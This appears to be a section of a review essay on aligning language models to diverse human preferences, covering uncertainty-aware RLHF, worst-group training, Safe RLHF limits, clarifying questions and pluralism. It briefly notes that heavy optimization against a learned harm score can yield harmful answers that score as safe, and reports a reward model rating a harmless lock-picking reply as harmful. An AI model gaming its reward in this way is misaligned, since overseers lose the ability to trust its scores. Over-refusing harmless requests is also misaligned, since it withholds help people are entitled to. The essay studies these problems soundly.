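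Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ran training experiments on three language models with at most 7 billion parameters. In each of seven tests, they trained 80 models in the ordinary way and 80 with a KL penalty that grew with the variance of an answer's score. Both groups had the same average quality, but the models with the variance-based penalty were less likely to end up worse than the starting model. The largest drop in that risk was from 36 to 7 percent, and the smallest was from 29 to 24 percent.

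Part of the benefit may come from training that changed the models less. In six of the tests, AI judges gave each answer a range of scores between 1 and 100, and even a narrow range made the cautious version's KL penalty heavier than the ordinary version's. A developer might get some of the same protection just by raising β.

Those six tests also don't separate noise from pluralism. The researchers told the judges to represent a diverse population and to widen the range where people would disagree, then treated the midpoint as the answer's true quality. More labels reduce uncertainty about the average but not the disagreement between people. A developer who counts that disagreement as variance will keep steering the model away from divisive answers, however much data they collect.

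The same caution can apply without training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) studies a version of best-of-N selection that keeps the answer whose score has the highest lower bound, instead of the answer with the highest score.

### If people want different things

When an assistant knows who is asking, a developer can optimize toward that person's preference, because nobody else receives the result. But there is usually little evidence about any one person. In PRISM-X, training on everyone's choices accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, so a sensible system would start from the shared preference and move toward the individual's as that person makes more choices.

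When the assistant doesn't know, one model has to serve everybody. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training for whichever group is worst off:

maximize (lowest expected reward of any group) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The method first groups annotators by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats. During training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updates the language model to increase that group's expected reward.

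Suppose the 70 people and the 30 people each get a reward of 1 from their preferred necklace answer and 0 from the other. Without the KL penalty, the best policy is to give each answer half the time. The 30 go from almost never getting their answer to getting it half the time, but the share of all users who get what they want falls from 70 to 50 percent. The best policy would be the same if the minority were 1 percent of users. If a compromise, such as a two-sentence recommendation with an offer of the full list, were worth 0.8 to both groups, it would serve them better than the even split, and the rule would always choose it.

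Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 as the annotator. For one pair, an ordinary reward model predicted 70 percent of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 42 percent, worse than guessing. The table gives average win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 using each group's preferences.

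| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One score, first group ten times as large | 55% | 45% |
| One score, groups of equal size | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin | 57% | 57% |

Balancing the data gave the second group about two thirds of the gain it got from MaxMin. With only 50 test prompts, the remaining 4-point difference could easily be chance. A developer who can identify the groups might therefore try equal weights first.

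A worst-group rule also needs scores that are comparable between groups, and people's choices don't provide them. Adding 1 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reduces the problem of mixed scales by measuring each answer against the reward structure of its own preference group. *MPO* (2025) shows that a worst-group rule still weights the groups, because it amounts to a weighted sum of their rewards, with the weights chosen to be as unfavorable as possible.

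The choice of groups also matters. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves a guarantee for each group that becomes much stronger when the group's members nearly agree. It measures disagreement as the average value members would get from their own favorite answers, minus the highest average that one shared policy can give them. This is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for all 100 necklace judges together, and zero for the 70 and the 30 separately. Groups defined by age or gender would gain little, since their members often disagree.

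A minimum for each group can also guide data collection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer first buys enough labels to bring every group up to a set level, then spends the rest of the budget where the remaining losses are largest.

### If objectives conflict

If everyone agrees that the long answer is more thorough and the short one is quicker to use, more labels will show how annotators weighed the two qualities, but someone still has to decide how much each should count. Averaging Ana's and Ben's weights makes the answers tie, so a developer who used the average would have no reason to train a model to prefer either.

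Instead of weighing everything, the developer can maximize one quality and set a limit on another. Safe RLHF does this with helpfulness and harm:

maximize expected helpfulness − β × KL(new model, starting model), with expected harm ≤ d

During training, the algorithm subtracts λ × (harm − d) from the reward. It raises λ while average harm is above the limit d, so that exceeding the limit brings a larger penalty.

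A limit on the average can allow extreme answers. If the developer caps necklace answers at an average of 150 words, a model could comply by giving the 356-word answer 32 percent of the time and the 53-word answer otherwise. That may be tolerable for length, but few developers would accept a model that keeps average harm low but occasionally gives very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors to Safe RLHF that replace the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of harm. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model writes, without retraining it.

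In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) keep a limit on average harm but replace the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. They prove that the excess harm shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. They decided against a limit on each answer because they expected it to make training brittle.

They also changed how the model learns what counts as harmful. A model trained on pairs has to rate one of two harmless answers as more harmful, and five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe". As a result, the comparisons can push a safe answer over the limit. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the reply was to call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's model gave this reply a harm score of 0.80, while a classifier trained on separate safety labels gave it 0.05. Human evaluators preferred the new system's answers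 to those of earlier methods in about 60 percent of comparisons, a result that reflects both changes.

A developer can also combine weights and limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes an objective with weights for the qualities that can be traded against each other and minimum levels for the rest. Once these are fixed, the developer can optimize as hard as the accuracy of the measurements allows. The harm score is learned, so enough optimization can still produce harmful answers that score as safe.

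### If the request leaves something out

When a missing fact would settle the choice, the assistant can ask for it. Let z be that fact, such as whether the user is in a hurry. A question is worth asking when this quantity is positive:

value of asking = average over z of (best score when z is known) − best average score when z is unknown − cost of asking

On the necklace request, guessing satisfies 70 percent of users and knowing what they want satisfies all of them. If satisfying a user is worth 1, the question is worth asking when the inconvenience of asking is less than 0.3. If 95 percent of users wanted the same thing, the question would be worth at most 0.05 and would mostly waste people's time.

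Once the assistant knows the fact z, it can use a score that depends on the prompt, z and the answer together. A developer can then optimize harder, after checking that people who are given z agree. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, giving judges invented context removed only about a tenth of the disagreement. If the gap is in the rating guidelines, asking users won't help. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another, recommends clearer instructions for such cases.

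*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues that a model should make a single choice among asking a question, refusing, admitting uncertainty and answering directly. Developers often train for direct answers and add the other responses as a separate layer.

This approach would fail if the reward penalized clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Eight were underspecified. On six of those, a model asked for clarification, and its response lost five times. Six cases are few, but the judge may be scoring a question as an incomplete answer. A fairer test would let the user reply and then score the finished conversation.

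### The cost of acting on the wrong explanation

The table shows how often users would get the necklace answer they want under three policies, not counting the annoyance of being asked a question. In the first row, everyone wants the long answer, but each person picks it only 70 percent of the time and replies to a question just as inconsistently.

| Source of the 70–30 split | Always give the long answer | Repeat the person's last choice | Ask first |
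|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Lasting preferences | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Needs that change with each request | 70% | 58% | 100% |

Mistaking noise for pluralism gives the worse answer to the 30 percent of users who happened to choose it last time. Mistaking pluralism for noise also fails 30 percent of users, but they are the same people every time. A developer who thought the three rows equally likely would do best by asking users which answer they want, as long as asking lowered satisfaction by less than 10 points.

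A conflict between objectives has no row in the table because the right answer depends on how someone weights the objectives. If the developer mistakes the conflict for noise, training locks in the labelers' weighting. Mistaking it for pluralism can be worse, because an assistant that adapts to each user's balance of helpfulness and safety would give the most dangerous help to the users who care least about safety.

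### Are reliable averages enough?

The main objection is that a developer building one model for millions of people needs only the average preference, which is easy to measure accurately. Individual disagreements would then hardly matter, whatever their cause.

*LLMAdBench*, the study of advertisements in chatbot answers, seems to support the objection. The researchers used 12 annotators' choices to score four ad positions, with the scores adding up to 1. After a standard correction, the overall preference scores from random halves of the 258 conversations correlated at 0.975 with sponsorship labels on the ads and 0.966 without them.

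Another batch of similar conversations would probably produce nearly the same ranking of the averages. That makes the ranking useful for choosing a default or comparing two models, even with noisy labels. However, the same 12 people supplied the choices in both halves, so the result doesn't show that 12 other people would agree.

A ranking can also be stable when people are closely split. For unlabeled ads, a position late in the answer scored 0.352 and the end scored 0.281. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people who preferred one of the two picked the late position about 56 percent of the time. The other 44 percent of choices could reflect noise, different tastes or conversations that suited an ad at the end. With ties as a third option, the best model's predictions matched individual judgments only 50.5 percent of the time for labeled ads and 55.8 percent for unlabeled ones.

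Two reliable averages can even lead to different choices. Annotators also said which unlabeled ad they would be more likely to click, and on that question the end scored 0.325 and the late position 0.199, with a reliability of 0.957. Better measurement can't settle whether the developer should serve readers or advertisers. Adding the sponsorship label also changed the overall ranking, putting the end first.

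With enough judges, the 70–30 split on the necklace pair would be just as repeatable whether the minority judged carelessly, strongly preferred short answers or pictured a different user. The objection succeeds if the disagreement is noise or if the differences between people are too slight to justify serving them separately, but a high reliability figure doesn't establish either.

### Three positions on the target

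One view is that alignment should target the average preference. This requires only ordinary comparisons, counts every annotator's preferences, and, when answers can't vary between users, pleases more people than choosing answers in proportion to their support. The strongest objection is that averaging sacrifices some people's preferences even when an assistant could have satisfied everyone. The average also depends on which answers the developer chose to compare, because an ordinary reward model learns something close to a Borda count.

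Another view is that a model should preserve the variety in what people want. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the proportions a population would. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. Matching a population also copies its mistakes. And a reply that covers every view doesn't help a user who wanted a short answer about a necklace.

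*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target. It argues that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We similarly judge doctors by standards of care as well as by how much patients like them. The strongest objection is that people disagree about standards too, as the contradictory proposals in Collective Constitutional AI showed. Standards also leave much undecided, since a good assistant could give either answer about the necklace.

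These positions can be combined. An assistant can use standards to exclude false or dangerous answers, then choose among the rest by the user's own preferences, or by the average preference when it knows nothing about the user. People would then need to agree only on what to exclude, which is probably easier than agreeing on the best answer. They would still argue about how much the standards should exclude.

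### Disagreements a developer shouldn't honor

Suppose the long necklace answer claimed that silver never tarnishes, and the 70 people who picked it didn't notice the mistake. Their choice would be no reason to teach the model that claim. A model that matched the split would repeat it 70 percent of the time, and hard optimization would make the model repeat it almost every time. Zhou and colleagues argue that training shouldn't reinforce a false answer just because users find it reassuring. In such cases, they treat truthfulness as a constraint rather than a quality to trade off against others.

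The developer could point out the error and ask the annotators to choose again. Those who switch had made a mistake, while those who keep their choice may think the rest of the answer outweighs one wrong sentence. The developer can respect how they weigh the two and still correct the sentence.

Some apparent errors are reasonable answers to a different reading of the question. Malaysia's independence, for example, has two defensible dates. When experts dispute a fact, the model should describe the dispute, because a vote among annotators can't settle it. A user's preference also carries less weight when other people bear the consequences, as with a request for someone else's private data.

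Calling an unwelcome preference an error is convenient for a developer, so the developer needs evidence about the claim itself, such as a source showing that silver tarnishes. No comparable source could show that someone is wrong to want a short answer. Being outvoted isn't evidence of a mistake, since the majority is wrong in the silver example.
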